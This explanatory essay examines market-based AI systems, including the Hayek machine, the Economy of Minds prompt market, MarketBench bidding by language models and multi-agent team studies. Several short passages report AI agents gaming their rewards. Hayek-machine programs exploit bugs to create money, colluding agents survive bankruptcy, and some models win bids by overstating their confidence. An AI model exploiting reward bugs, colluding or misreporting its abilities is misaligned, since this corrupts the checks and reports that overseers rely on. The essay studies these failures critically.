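People may overpay for an asset even when they have perfect information about it. In *Bubbles, Crashes, and Endogenous Expectations in Experimental Spot Asset Markets* (Smith, Suchanek and Williams, 1988), traders bought and sold an asset that paid a dividend at the end of each of 15 or 30 periods. Everyone received the same dividend and knew its probabilities beforehand.

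If the average dividend were 20 cents, for example, the asset would be worth $3.00 at the start of a 15-period market, $2.80 after the first dividend, and 20 cents just before the last. Although anyone could do this sum, prices rose above the asset's value and then crashed in 14 of 22 experiments.

These traders could resell what they bought, unlike the buyers in Smith's earlier markets. It can make sense to pay $4 for an asset worth $3 if you expect somebody to pay $5 for it later. Smith and colleagues found that the more bids outnumbered offers in one period, the more prices tended to rise in the next. So although a rising price reduces demand in the tin market, it doesn't have to when buyers take it as a sign that the price will keep rising.

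Bubbles became less common as traders gained experience. The same paper reports that prices seemed to settle early near the asset's value in only four of 26 experiments, and that all four used experienced traders. Traders apparently had to live through a crash before they stopped relying on someone else to buy at a higher price. Few American home buyers or bankers in 2005 had that experience, because the last large nationwide fall in house prices was in the 1930s.

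### What has to be in place

Three conditions separated the successes from the failures, though none was enough by itself. Some traders had to know something useful and be able to bet on the price rising or falling, what they were betting on needed its own traded price, and the outcome had to arrive before people ran out of money or patience.

The Challenger case met all three conditions to some degree. A trader who suspected the boosters could sell Thiokol and buy Rockwell, and the investigation pointed to the boosters within two weeks. The laboratory traders had an even clearer case, since each of their three tickets stood for exactly one possible answer. In Smith's bubble experiments, the asset had a price and paid dividends on time, but nobody had private knowledge that trading could reveal.

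Until 2006, investors had no common price for mortgage securities and no easy way to bet against them. It also took years to find out whether the underlying loans were bad. Most subprime loans had a low interest rate for the first two or three years, after which the borrower usually needed a new loan. While house prices were rising, borrowers who couldn't afford their loans could refinance, so bad loans looked much like good ones. Someone who correctly predicted in 2003 that house prices would fall would have seemed wrong for years.

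A question-answering tree could use bets if its parent nodes had a list of possible answers and could soon check which was right. For example, a parent could ask many nodes to bet on which of four proofs contains an error, because a proof checker would then identify the faulty one. But there is still no such check for choosing how to approach an unfamiliar problem.

The mortgage arithmetic also applies when several nodes answer the same question. If the nodes are copies of one person, they will probably get the same questions wrong, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. They would also tend to be optimistic about the same things, so a betting market among them might have nobody like Burry to take the other side.

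## Software agents that bid for the right to act

Copies of one worker can behave differently if they have different instructions, and a market might show which instructions are worth following. Since the 1980s, computer scientists have built small markets in which pieces of software buy and sell the right to take the next step on a problem. This approach is called market-based reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning means training a system by reward, which is difficult when the reward comes only after many steps, because it is unclear which steps contributed to it.

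### From the bucket brigade to the Hayek machine

Holland (1985) proposed an early solution called the bucket brigade, after a line of people passing buckets of water towards a fire. The agents are simple rules that each respond to certain messages by posting another. An active rule pays a fraction of its wealth to the rules that were active just before it, and the environment rewards the rules that are active when the problem is solved. A rule early in the chain never receives that reward directly, but it tends to gain wealth if the rules that pay it do.

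In practice, chains of more than a few rules were rarely stable. In *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy*, Baum and Durdanovic (2000) blame the way the rules shared rewards. All the rules active at the moment of success got an equal share, so a rule could make money just by being active then, even if its action did harm.

Baum's *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots* proposed the Hayek machine, which sells the whole problem to one program at a time. In the version that Baum and Durdanovic tested, each program computes the action it would take next and bids its estimate of what the result would be worth, up to its total wealth. The highest bidder pays the previous winner, takes its action, and later receives the next winner's bid. Rich programs create mutated copies of themselves, and programs that lose money disappear.

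Baum and Durdanovic's best-known test used stacks of coloured blocks. The programs had to copy one stack using blocks from three others, and they received a reward only for declaring a correct copy finished. They began as random code. In the best run, they learned to solve almost 90% of puzzles with a target stack of 200 blocks, with hundreds of programs acting one after another. Other learning methods solved puzzles with at most eight blocks. Without being assigned roles, most programs specialised in adding the right blocks, some in removing wrong ones, and a few in declaring the copy finished.

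In this run, a built-in instruction that counted the correct blocks helped the programs. Without it, they solved stacks of about 20 to 50 blocks, depending on the version. But the method that managed eight blocks had the same instruction, so the comparison still favours the market.

The programs' success depended heavily on the rules of the market. When Baum and Durdanovic picked the winning bidder by lottery, with better odds for higher bids, the programs never got past six blocks. When bugs in the code let programs create money, they quickly learned to exploit the bugs and stopped cooperating on the puzzles.

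The machine also got stuck on Rubik's cube. As the cube came closer to being solved, the next useful piece of code became too long to find by random mutation. Payments could reward useful code once it existed, but did little to help the machine find it.

### Prompts that earn money

Language models can write new instructions and correct old ones, so they may be better at finding ideas. *Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a market in which every agent runs the same language model. The agents differ only in their prompts, bids and wealth. Each agent has one prompt that sets when it steps in and another that sets what it does.

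1. Each agent looks at the current state of the work and decides, using its first prompt, whether it should act. The agents that answer yes are eligible.
2. The eligible agent with the highest bid wins, with ties broken at random.
3. The winner pays its bid to the previous winner and takes one step. The first winner has nobody to pay, so its bid goes to the system.
4. The agents hold another auction, and so on until the task ends. The last agent to act receives the reward, if there is one.

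Every agent also pays rent periodically, so an agent that never acts eventually runs out of money. Bankrupt agents leave and new ones join. Some newcomers are copies of the richest agent with small changes to the prompt, a method Qi and colleagues call exploitation. Others come from exploration, in which the model rewrites a failed agent's prompt to correct the failure or try something different.

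The first time a new agent is eligible to act, the system sets its bid slightly above the highest rival bid, which guarantees that the agent wins once and gets a trial. The bid never changes after that.

### One success and one failure

Suppose a planner, an executor and a verifier each start with 10 units of money. They bid 2, 4 and 6, a correct answer earns 10, and rent is 1 per task. They get the first task right and the second one wrong. The numbers are illustrative, but the payments follow Qi and colleagues' rules.

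| | Planner | Executor | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Planner pays 2 to the system | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| Executor pays 4 to planner | 12 | 6 | 10 |
| Verifier pays 6 to executor | 12 | 12 | 4 |
| Correct answer: verifier receives 10 | 12 | 12 | 14 |
| All pay rent | 11 | 11 | 13 |
| Planner pays 2 to the system | 9 | 11 | 13 |
| Executor pays 4 to planner | 13 | 7 | 13 |
| Verifier pays 6 to executor | 13 | 13 | 7 |
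| Wrong answer: no reward | 13 | 13 | 7 |
| All pay rent | 12 | 12 | 6 |

The planner and executor earn the same from the failure as from the success. The verifier bears the whole loss, even if a bad plan caused the failure.

The planner may lose money later. One more failure would bankrupt the verifier. The other agents would then get back the wealth they had before that task and retry it without the verifier. Suppose the verifier's replacement has no rivals and bids 0.1. The executor now pays 4 for the right to act and gets only 0.1 back, so with rent it loses nearly 5 per task. If the executor also goes bankrupt and its replacement bids very little, the planner starts losing money too. Each bankruptcy thus moves the blame back one place, and a good executor may go bankrupt in the process. This kind of credit assignment needs many tasks and agents that keep their wealth from one task to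 the next.

Good replacements push bids back up. If the best verifier is right 80% of the time, acting at that point is worth 8 on average. A verifier that bids more than 8 eventually goes bankrupt. One that bids less makes a profit, and its copies enter with slightly higher bids. Qi and colleagues prove that the highest surviving bid ends up within that small margin of the value of acting.

Their proof assumes that the same situation keeps recurring, that payoffs don't drift and that good newcomers keep arriving. It also concerns the very long run. If each newcomer raises the bid by 0.1, a bid that starts at 0.1 needs 79 newcomers to reach 8. The agents trained on only 30 finance tasks, so their bids were probably still quite rough. Qi and colleagues call the approximation coarse.

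A fixed bid can also let an agent profit from its own mistake at another agent's expense. Suppose the verifier finds a mistake, the executor tries again, and the verifier approves the second attempt. The executor has paid 4 twice and received 6 twice, for a profit of 4 before rent. It would have made only 2 by getting the step right the first time. The verifier makes 2 instead of the 4 it would have made if the first attempt had been correct. It is still right to catch the mistake, since approving a wrong answer would have cost it 6. Baum and Durdanovic describe a similar problem in earlier systems, where agents go broke unless, on average, the agents that follow them bid more than they do.

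Their own programs could partly avoid this by basing their bids on the position they expected to reach, so a bad step would tend to attract a low bid. Economy of Minds could achieve something similar if separate agents with lower bids specialised in flawed work, but it has no rule to ensure this.

### Best runs and average runs

Qi and colleagues tested the system on five kinds of task. In two of them, they strictly limited what each agent could do. Agents working on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, could write only 64 to 256 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time. On the finance tasks, which ask about company filings, each agent had one of four research tools. In the other three kinds of task, agents had separate roles, such as planning or checking.

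| Task | Economy of Minds, average | Economy of Minds, best run | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, accuracy | 43.9% | 57.0% | 51.9% for one unrestricted agent |
| Finance, accuracy | 52.5% | 65.0% | 45.0% for one unrestricted agent |
| Science questions, accuracy | 8.5% | 20.0% | 1.8% average and 5.0% best for GEA |
| Chip design, energy × delay (lower is better) | 39.3 across 24 designs | not given | 43.1 for one unrestricted agent |
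| Cloud data transfer, cost (lower is better) | 673 | 657 | 930 for OpenEvolve |

GEA is a system of unrestricted agents that improve by sharing experience, and OpenEvolve repeatedly revises a program with a single coding agent.

On MATH, the economy beat the unrestricted agent only in its best run. Its average was eight points lower. *Building an Economy of AI Minds* (John, 2026), an article for Harvard's Kempner Institute, gives only the best run's 57%, which makes the result sound stronger than it is. The 51.9% used for comparison is the language model's officially reported score, so the test conditions may have differed. Still, the agents started at 15.9%, so even the average run improved a lot. Qi and colleagues deliberately used weak models for this test to see how much the market could add.

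The finance result is better because the average also beats the single agent. But the test had only 20 questions, so the 7.5-point gap is about one and a half questions. GEA and a group of agents that debated without payments both scored 50.0%, half a question below the economy's average. The science test also had 20 questions, so an average of 8.5% is fewer than two correct answers.

The result is clearest on the cloud task, where the agents had to rewrite a program to send data between regions as cheaply as possible. The original program cost about 1,035. The economy's three attempts averaged 673, and the best was close to that average. A team of agents that made the same number of attempts without evolving reached only 999. The agents also had unusually good feedback on this task, because a simulator calculated the cost of every program they submitted. Each attempt began from the last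 working version.

In chip design, the agents had to arrange the calculations of an image-recognition network on a processor. They repeatedly found the same efficient arrangement, which keeps partial results in fast memory, without being told about it. Their average score was 39.3, where lower is better, compared with 43.1 for a single agent running the same model and 80.2 for DOSA, a specialised search method.

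None of this shows that a market is the best way to use a given amount of computing. John reports that the researchers still plan to compare three uses of the same computing budget: adding more agents, training a model better, and giving a single model more computation per problem.

### Which parts of the market helped?

To find out what produced the gains, Qi and colleagues removed parts of the system and repeated the finance test.

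| Version | Average | Best run |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 52.5% | 65.0% |
| No auctions | 48.0% | 58.5% |
| No copying of successful agents | 33.5% | 60.0% |
| No exploration | 26.0% | 40.0% |

Removing the auctions lowered the average by 4.5 points, or about one question. Removing either of the two ways of creating agents lowered it far more. In the run that Qi and colleagues plot, the agents scored 45.0% before any training, so training with only one of the two ways seems to have been worse than not training at all.

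Exploration, in which a language model tries to improve a failed agent's instructions, helped most. It resembles management more than pricing. The market mostly determines which agents' instructions need rewriting and which are worth copying, and it is hard to say how much the payments helped with that. A good test would be to keep the evolution but divide each reward equally among the agents, since Baum and Durdanovic would expect that version to fail.

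The exact sums of money seem to matter less. On MATH, Qi and colleagues tried charging ten times the rent, paying a fifth of the reward, and paying four times the reward. These changes gave averages of 39.0% to 41.8%, compared with 43.9% for the original settings. No altered version had a best run above 47.0%, so the original's best run of 57.0% may be partly luck.

The science tasks show in more detail how evolution changed the prompts. The executor's instructions were at first to complete the next unfinished part, show its working, and check signs and units. Five generations later, they were also to look for symmetries, count the equations and unknowns before solving anything, and substitute its result into the original equations. Descendants of this one agent took part in nine of the eleven successful episodes. Some of these habits came from physics and chemistry problems but were useful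 in later biology problems. Qi and colleagues note that they traced these changes without testing whether any particular instruction caused a success.

As the executor learned to check its own work, other agents had less to do. An early success, on a problem about superconducting circuits, took ten steps and five roles. A later one, on protein purification, took three steps, although 14 agents were available. This is a little awkward for the argument from markets, because the economy improved partly by dividing the work less.

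It didn't always go that way, as another late success again took ten steps. On the finance tasks, Qi and colleagues added an agent with all four tools to see if it would take over. Its line grew briefly and then shrank back to one agent, while the lines specialising in company filings and web searches grew to between five and eight agents each. The generalist's prompt had filled with broad advice about being careful, while the specialists' prompts covered the mistakes they were likely to make.

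People also made the first division of the work. Chloe Su, the second author, told John that humans don't need to predefine how the agents collaborate. That is true of the order in which the agents act, but the researchers divided the work among planners, executors and verifiers from the start. In the cloud task, they defined six roles and allowed only one of them to act near the end. The market then produced good ways to use these roles, but the researchers had already decided that a problem needs a plan and a check.

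### Can a fixed bid be a price?

John writes that agents estimate how well suited they are to a step and bid accordingly. That describes the Hayek machine better than Economy of Minds, where a formula sets each bid from the bids of rivals, so a newcomer's bid is not evidence of its ability. The bid becomes more informative if the agent survives many auctions, because an agent that bid too much would probably have gone bankrupt.

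When tin becomes expensive, bronze makers see the new price and buy less. In Economy of Minds, agents decide what to do by looking only at the work in front of them. A change in another agent's bid affects their profits, and therefore which of them survive and have descendants, but not how each one acts. A bronze market that worked this way would adjust to expensive tin only when some bronze makers went out of business.

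This is very slow price feedback, and it only loosely fits Hayek's idea of a price. The fit is closer for agents earlier in a chain. They receive more when they leave the work in a state that later agents can profit from, and neither they nor the system need information about why that state is profitable.

Qi and colleagues also tried letting the language model choose the bids and making bids proportional to wealth, as in Holland's system. The fixed rule, which used less price feedback, gave better results. They connect this with Baum's finding that adaptive bids can produce speculative bubbles. An agent can overpay without losing money as long as the next one overpays more, much like the traders in Smith's bubble experiments.

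At test time, the researchers switched off payments, rent and births. The bids then only ranked the agents, so a priority list would have worked as well. The system needed repeated trials and persistent wealth to learn, but it could answer a new question without them.

Developers of question-answering trees could therefore train the nodes' instructions in a market, using questions with known answers, then freeze them and run the tree once on a new question. This probably works better the more the new question resembles the training questions. On MATH, accuracy with the Llama model rose to roughly 55–70% on the three easiest levels but only from about 10% to 20% on the hardest, even though training included problems from every level. Training that began with the hardest problems ended about ten points lower.

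The training also depends on an outside judge, either a person who can tell whether the answer to each practice problem is right or a simulator that can measure it. If the judge rewards a persuasive mistake, the agents that produced it grow richer and leave more descendants. Qi and colleagues show that bankruptcy doesn't reliably remove a group of colluding agents, because payments within the group cancel out and the group can survive as long as it doesn't lose money overall.

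### Wide markets and price recursion

In all these auctions, the winner buys the right to act on the whole problem, so an agent must value all of it to bid sensibly. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2025), in *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond*, call this a deep market. They propose a wide market, which divides the state of the problem into separate goods. An agent can then buy some iron ore without valuing the rest of the world, and many agents can work at once. This is much closer to the tin market and to a tree with several branches.

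Their main theorem is that for any fully connected neural network of a standard type, some deep market performs the same calculation. In the proof, each winning agent computes one layer, and the only agents with any money are those whose calculations already match the network. So a market can represent a neural network, but the theorem doesn't show that trading would find the right agents.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh assume that some procedure can find prices that balance supply and demand in wide markets, although they note that finding such prices is often intractable. They expect wide markets to work much better than deep ones, but leave open how to express standard learning problems as wide markets. They also suggest that a market could improve any part of itself, because a trader who makes a useful change would profit from it. They say this idea still needs formal results.

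Price recursion is a more exact link between markets and learning. It means the price of a good equals its direct usefulness plus the value of what its next user can make from it. Suppose a mill sends half its flour to a baker who turns each sack into two trays of bread worth 3 each, and half to another who turns each sack into a cake worth 5. A sack is worth 6 at the first bakery and 5 at the second, so the average sack earns 5.5. Reinforcement learning finds the value of a position in the same way, by averaging the values of what could come next. The first bakery pays 0.5 more than average, so the mill should send it more flour. If bread gets cheaper as more is baked, the mill stops shifting flour when both bakers pay the same.

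This recursion follows from calculus if the network of producers has no loops and output changes smoothly with input. For a single chain of factories, the parallel with neural networks extends beyond prices as derivatives to training itself. If each factory adjusts its own methods in small steps to increase its profit at current prices, it makes exactly the adjustments that standard training would make to the matching layer of a neural network.

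Calculus doesn't determine how quickly the mill shifts its flour. One convenient rule multiplies each baker's share by the exponential of the price it pays, then rescales the shares to add up to one. In the example, the split would go from 50–50 to about 73–27 in one step. The rule has the same form as Bayes' rule for updating beliefs, with prices in the role of evidence. But it is an assumption about how markets behave, so the resemblance doesn't show that markets reason like good statisticians. The rule leaves out how much money the traders have and whether they act strategically. It also takes what consumers want as given, so something outside the market has to supply the reward.

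An auction for the right to act can put a price on a lemma, which neither the recursion nor Wentworth's derivatives can do, because an agent can bid to continue a proof once somebody has proved lemma B. But that bid is a good guide to the lemma's value only if agents have worked on many similar proofs and seen which ones succeeded.

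## Language models that bid for whole tasks

A simpler kind of market sells each task whole. Several language models each name a price for a task, and one of them does all the work. Bidders need to estimate how likely they are to succeed and what the attempt will cost, but not what a half-finished proof is worth to someone else. *MarketBench* (Fradkin and Krishnan, 2026) tested whether language models can estimate their own chances of success and costs.

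### Why bidding could help

Fradkin and Krishnan start with a model of one customer and two workers, one more capable but more expensive than the other. Suppose a finished task is worth $10 to the customer, and an attempt costs $1 from the cheap worker and $3 from the strong one. Either worker could do 50% of the tasks, only the strong one could do another 30%, only the cheap one could do 10%, and neither could do the last 10%. With these invented numbers, the customer's options compare as follows.

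| Rule | Tasks finished | Average cost | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always use the cheap worker | 60% | $1.00 | $5.00 |
| Always use the strong worker | 80% | $3.00 | $5.00 |
| Always use both at once | 90% | $4.00 | $5.00 |
| Let the workers bid | 90% | $1.50 | $7.50 |
| Try the cheap worker, then the strong one if that fails | 90% | $2.20 | $6.80 |

In the bidding version, each worker can accurately predict whether it will succeed at the task, and the customer pays only for success. A worker that predicts failure doesn't bid, and the cheaper of the remaining workers wins. Fradkin and Krishnan prove that this never does worse than any of the first three rules. They don't consider the rule in the last row, which requires only a way to tell whether the first attempt worked, not workers that can predict their own success. In this example, that rule achieves nearly three quarters of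 the improvement that bidding does.

Bidding can help even when workers are uncertain, as long as their estimates contain something the customer doesn't already know. Fradkin and Krishnan argue that customers would still lack some information after testing all of the few leading models, because even a thorough test doesn't fully predict which new tasks a model will solve, and agents from other companies come with tools and stored information that the customer can't see.

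### A break-even bid

In the main test, a formula turns a model's stated chance of success, p, into a bid. A model that wins a task pays for its tokens, receives a payment if it succeeds, and loses $2 if it fails. It breaks even on average if the payment is

(token cost + 2 × (1 − p)) / p

If the tokens cost 5 cents and the model estimates an 80% chance of success, it bids (0.05 + 0.40) / 0.8, or about 56 cents. It would bid 20 cents at 93% and $1.25 at 63%.

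Each model bid alone against a customer whose maximum price was a random amount between zero and $1. If the bid was no higher than the maximum, the model got the task at the maximum price. A bid of $1.25 can never win, and a model that expects to spend 5 cents on tokens can win a task only if its stated chance of success is at least 68%. The token estimate affects the bid much less than the stated chance of success does. A model that is 80% confident and expects to spend 1 cent instead of 5 lowers its bid only from 56 cents to 51.

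### Six models estimate their chances

The tasks were 93 real bugs in Python software, with tests that check whether a fix works. Each model read a bug's description, then estimated its chance of fixing the bug in one attempt and how many tokens it would use. In the table, the possible profit is what a model would earn if it could predict exactly which bugs it would fix.

| Model | Stated chance | Bugs fixed | Tokens expected | Tokens used | Auctions won | Profit per task | Possible profit |
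|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 92.9% | 80.6% | 1,801 | 55,969 | 84.6% | $0.303 | $0.391 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.5% | 80.6% | 14,774 | 35,820 | 28.2% | $0.080 | $0.260 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.8% | 77.4% | 18,333 | 53,085 | 29.3% | $0.064 | $0.288 |
| GPT-5.2-pro | 66.3% | 79.6% | 2,647 | 3,970 | 5.3% | $0.007 | $0.227 |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.2% | 80.6% | 2,909 | 25,036 | 5.4% | $0.006 | $0.385 |
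| GPT-5-mini | 61.4% | 75.3% | 2,595 | 28,276 | 21.6% | $0.050 | $0.375 |

The models were about equally good at fixing bugs but differed greatly in confidence. GPT-5.2 fixed as many as Gemini but priced itself out of nearly every auction. Gemini was overconfident, which helped it because it had no rivals and could fix most of the bugs. Only the two Claude models made forecasts that were more accurate than using the model's average success rate for every bug.

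However, GPT-5.2's 63% may be more sensible than it looks. The success rates come from a set-up in which models could run tests and revise their work. On 50 of these tasks, GPT-5.2 fixed 37 bugs in that set-up, but only 24 in a more basic one that gave it two attempts without those tools. Lower confidence would have been justified for a model expecting poor tools.

The token estimates are harder to excuse. All six models underestimated how many tokens they would use, and Gemini used 31 times its estimate. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) points out that AI buyers' mistakes needn't distort prices in a large market if the mistakes are independent and average out to zero. The same should hold for sellers, but these six all erred in the same direction, so adding similar bidders would not correct a price that was too low.

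Fradkin and Krishnan then told each model how it had done on the other tasks and how far its confidence had been off. The average stated chance of success rose from 72.7% to 80.6%, close to the true rate of 79.0%. But average profit didn't improve, going from 8.5 cents per task to 8.2. A model can learn its average success rate from its record, but the workers in the two-worker example know which particular tasks they can do. Even with their records, the six models' forecasts were on average slightly worse than using the same figure for every bug.

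*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that language models were almost perfectly honest under a rule that gives participants no reason to lie, so the trouble doesn't seem to be that models misunderstand auctions or lie in them. Gode and Sunder's random traders were the opposite, since they knew their own values but understood nothing about the market.

### The live market

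In a second experiment, the same six models competed for the 50 tasks. Each bidder stated its price and its chance of success, and the system gave it a score:

p × (90 − price) − (1 − p) × penalty − expected cost

A finished task was worth 90 credits. The model with the highest score wrote one fix, without running tests or revising it. If the fix failed, a different model could make a second and final attempt.

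The penalty for failure grew with the bidder's stated confidence, p, in proportion to 0.5 + p, so overconfident models lost more when they failed. But the score used the same p to estimate the chance of failure. Suppose the penalty is 45 × (0.5 + p), the price is 30 and the expected cost is 5. A model that claims a 60% chance of success scores 11.2, and one that claims 90% scores 42.7. Exaggerating therefore wins the task, and the larger penalty applies only later, if the model fails.

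| Version | Bugs fixed, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Market, first run | 29 |
| GPT-5.2 alone, with two attempts | 24 |
| Market, second run | 23 |
| One model assigns the tasks | 27 |
| Market in which bidders see their past records | 28 |
| GPT-5.2 with a better coding tool and twice the time | 35 |

In the first comparison, the market fixed 11 bugs that GPT-5.2 alone did not, and GPT-5.2 fixed 6 that the market did not. If the two were equally good, a gap this large would occur about 30% of the time. The market used about 10% more tokens per bug fixed.

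For the fourth version, Fradkin and Krishnan replaced the auction with a single call to GPT-5.2-pro, which read about the tasks and available workers and assigned the work. This version fixed four more bugs than the market they ran for comparison. They conclude that the market's original advantage came mainly from having six different models rather than from the bidding.

That seems likely, but the results are too noisy to rank the versions. The first two market runs used nominally the same rules, yet the second fixed six fewer bugs, a bigger difference than the market's lead over GPT-5.2 working alone. The second run did worse mainly because Gemini's aggressive bids won it more tasks, which it did badly. When bidders saw their past records and had to justify any estimate higher than those records, the market fixed 28 bugs.

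Better tools made more difference than the choice of worker, but the version that fixed 35 bugs used 321 million tokens, about 55 times as many as the first market run.

### Fifteen tasks, three ways to organise them

Krishnan later compared a market with two alternatives in *Why Coase needs Hayek*. The title refers to Ronald Coase, who argued that firms exist because using markets is costly. Krishnan wrote 15 tasks, five each in coding, reasoning and synthesis (combining material into a balanced answer). In the market, three models bid for each task, and if an answer was judged a failure, the task could go to another model. In the second arrangement, one strong model worked alone. In the third, a strong planner model split each task among three workers, looked for faults in their answers and revised the result.

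| | Average score, out of 10 | Total cost | Score on reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market | 7.2 | $1.34 | 7.1 |
| One strong model | 7.2 | $1.69 | 5.1 |
| Planner with three workers | 6.7 | $5.33 | 5.2 |

The market's lead on reasoning depended heavily on one probability problem. Only the market runs produced the correct answer, 10/33. If that answer scored 10 and the others zero, this problem alone would account for the two-point lead over the single model. Assuming all 15 tasks counted equally, the single model must have done about a point better than the market on the other ten tasks.

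In coding, the single model won two tasks and tied a third, while the planner and the market won one each. Krishnan thinks most of these tasks suited one continuous line of thought, because the programmer had to keep the design and all its special cases in mind together. The planner won a task of tidying up existing code, which divided cleanly into checking inputs, calculating discounts and assembling the result. In the market, 9 of the 15 coding runs went to GPT-5.2 and 2 to Claude Opus, and no model took the other 4. Those unattempted runs cost very little, which may partly explain why the market was cheap.

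Fifteen tasks are too few to support firm conclusions, and Krishnan doesn't explain in the article who marked the answers. That matters because each answer in the market was also judged to decide whether another model should try. If the same judge gave the final scores, the market could keep trying models until the judge accepted an answer, which the single model apparently could not do.

### Prices or second attempts?

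Krishnan himself says that the models are terrible at judging their own abilities, and that the market did well anyway because another model could try when the first one failed. This is a good reason to use several models, but it suggests that prices contributed little. The last row of the two-worker table shows how much a customer can gain from second attempts without any bidding.

Fradkin and Krishnan did not compare the market with a lottery that used the same models and checks but picked the first worker at random and sent failed tasks to a different one. If the lottery did about as well as the market, the bids would be adding nothing. Their closest comparison was a version in which one model assigned the tasks, and the auction showed no advantage over it.

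Second attempts also depend on an outside check, which was software tests in one experiment and a judge in the other. A tree of identical copies would gain less from second attempts, because copies tend to make the same mistakes.

Nobody in these markets divides the task either, though that is the step the argument from markets is supposed to explain. Of Krishnan's three arrangements, only the planner has to split a problem and combine the answers, as a top node does. It came last, which he attributes to those two jobs, since good workers can't make up for a bad split.

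### Teams without prices

A larger study, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), separates the effect of dividing work from the effect of using more computation by giving single agents and teams the same computing budget. It compared them in 260 configurations across six sets of tasks. Neither the centralised nor the decentralised teams used prices. In a centralised team, one agent assigns the work and checks the results, while in a decentralised team, all the agents discuss the task until they agree.

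| Task | Single agent | Centralised team | Decentralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | 60.9% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 31.9% | 34.7% |
| Office work | 62.9% | 62.1% | 66.4% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 50.6% | 49.4% |
| Crafting in Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | 33.2% |

Teams did much better on financial analysis, because one agent could read company filings while another followed the news and a third looked at operations. They did much worse at crafting, where each step depends on the one before. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone and crafted the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to look up the recipe and another to check the inventory, although the lookup took one step and every agent could already see the inventory. The team's messages then used up computation that the third agent needed.

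Averaged across all tasks and team types, working in teams changed performance by −0.3%. This fits Krishnan's results fairly well. A planner helps when a task separates cleanly, and a single agent is better when the work requires keeping track of the whole task. Kim and colleagues' teams also did slightly worse than single agents at fixing software on the same budget, which suggests caution about the market's 29 bugs.

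Kim and colleagues estimate that teams stop being worthwhile once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time, but this is only a rough guide. Decentralised teams still helped with office work, where single agents succeeded well over 45% of the time, and centralised teams did worse than single agents on command-line tasks, even though single agents succeeded only 34.4% of the time.

They also found that mistakes spread less when a central agent checked the work. By their measure of extra work caused by coordination failures, agents that never communicated amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 in centralised teams. But this measure didn't significantly predict success once they controlled for other differences between teams, and the teams' actual failure rates were only about 1.1 to 1.3 times those of single agents.

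### How well do models trade?

Bidders may also be bad at trading, even when they know what they want. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) simulated a market in which some agents shopped for customers and others sold for restaurants or building contractors. When the shopping agents received the three best matches for a request, some models came close to the best possible result. The agents did worse when they had to search for themselves. As the number of restaurants in the search results rose from 3 to 100, the customers' gains fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (on its lowest reasoning setting) and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.

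All the models also strongly preferred the first offer they received, which made a quick reply 10 to 30 times as valuable to a seller as a better offer. Competition can't do much to improve prices if buyers accept the first offer.

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude models traded real belongings on behalf of 69 employees and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In parallel trial markets, Claude Opus 4.5 represented some people and the smaller Haiku 4.5 represented others. The same item sold for $3.64 more on average when Opus was the seller, and one broken bicycle sold for $65 through Opus but $38 through Haiku. People rated the two models' deals as equally fair.

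So models can find trading partners and close deals without supervision, at least among friendly colleagues. But the price of the bicycle depended on which model was selling it, so it reflected bargaining skill as well as any scarcity of bicycles.

### Newer models and learned bids

Models have become much more capable since MarketBench, but it isn't clear that they predict their own success any better. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to pick open problems in geometry that it had at least a 50% chance of settling. It gave the problems it picked an average chance of 61.7% and settled 10.3% of them. Settling one open problem in ten is impressive, but a customer who paid according to the forecast would have lost a lot of money. The forecasts still had some use, since the model tended to give higher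 chances to the problems it settled. Khaitan and colleagues didn't fix how much effort each problem got, so the figures aren't directly comparable with MarketBench's.

Some of that overconfidence comes from letting the model choose the problems, because it tends to choose those whose difficulty it has underestimated. Auctions have the same effect, known as the winner's curse. Suppose six workers each have an 80% chance of completing a task, and each one's estimate of that chance is a random number between 70% and 90%. The estimates are unbiased, but the highest of the six averages about 87%.

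Models have done better at judging their own answers to easier questions. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 questions, and two judged their own answers better than the human tester did. But newer models were not always better at this than older ones. *Position* (2026) cites evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model's stated confidence less accurate, so training that improves a model's work may also make its bids less reliable.

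Designers can also stop relying on models' claims about themselves. The auction in *Agora* (2026) uses calibrated confidence instead. *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) goes further and gives each agent a small separate network that learns to bid from experience. As in Economy of Minds, the winner takes one step and sells the result to the next agent. Suppose an agent expects to spend 5 cents on its step and resell the result for 80 cents. The work is worth 75 cents to the agent, so if it bids 90% of that, it expects to make 7.5 cents. The agent raises this percentage after losing an auction and lowers it after winning, so its bids respond to competition, unlike the fixed bids in Economy of Minds.

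Gemp and colleagues tried this on questions whose answers lay in four separate collections of documents, with two rival agents searching each collection. The market answered 73.4% correctly, compared with 48.4% for a single agent running the same model. A larger model working alone reached 78.8% at about ten times the cost. When the agents learned to bid by a different method, the market answered only 40.0% correctly.

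It is hard to tell how much of the gain came from prices. The market learned over many rounds while the single agent did not, and the market's agents had specialised instructions. A central model also read each question and rated how relevant every agent was, so one part of the system did process the whole problem. On another test, which required combining facts from different paragraphs, the market scored about the same as a single agent (85.0% against 84.8%), and the central model accounted for about 94% of the market's cost.

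Prices have a clearer role in the mathematics test. After each attempt, some agents bid to improve the answer and another bid to submit it, and work continued only if a bid to improve it was the highest. The auction scored 74.8%, compared with 72.6% for a model simply asked to decide when to continue, and used only slightly more revisions.

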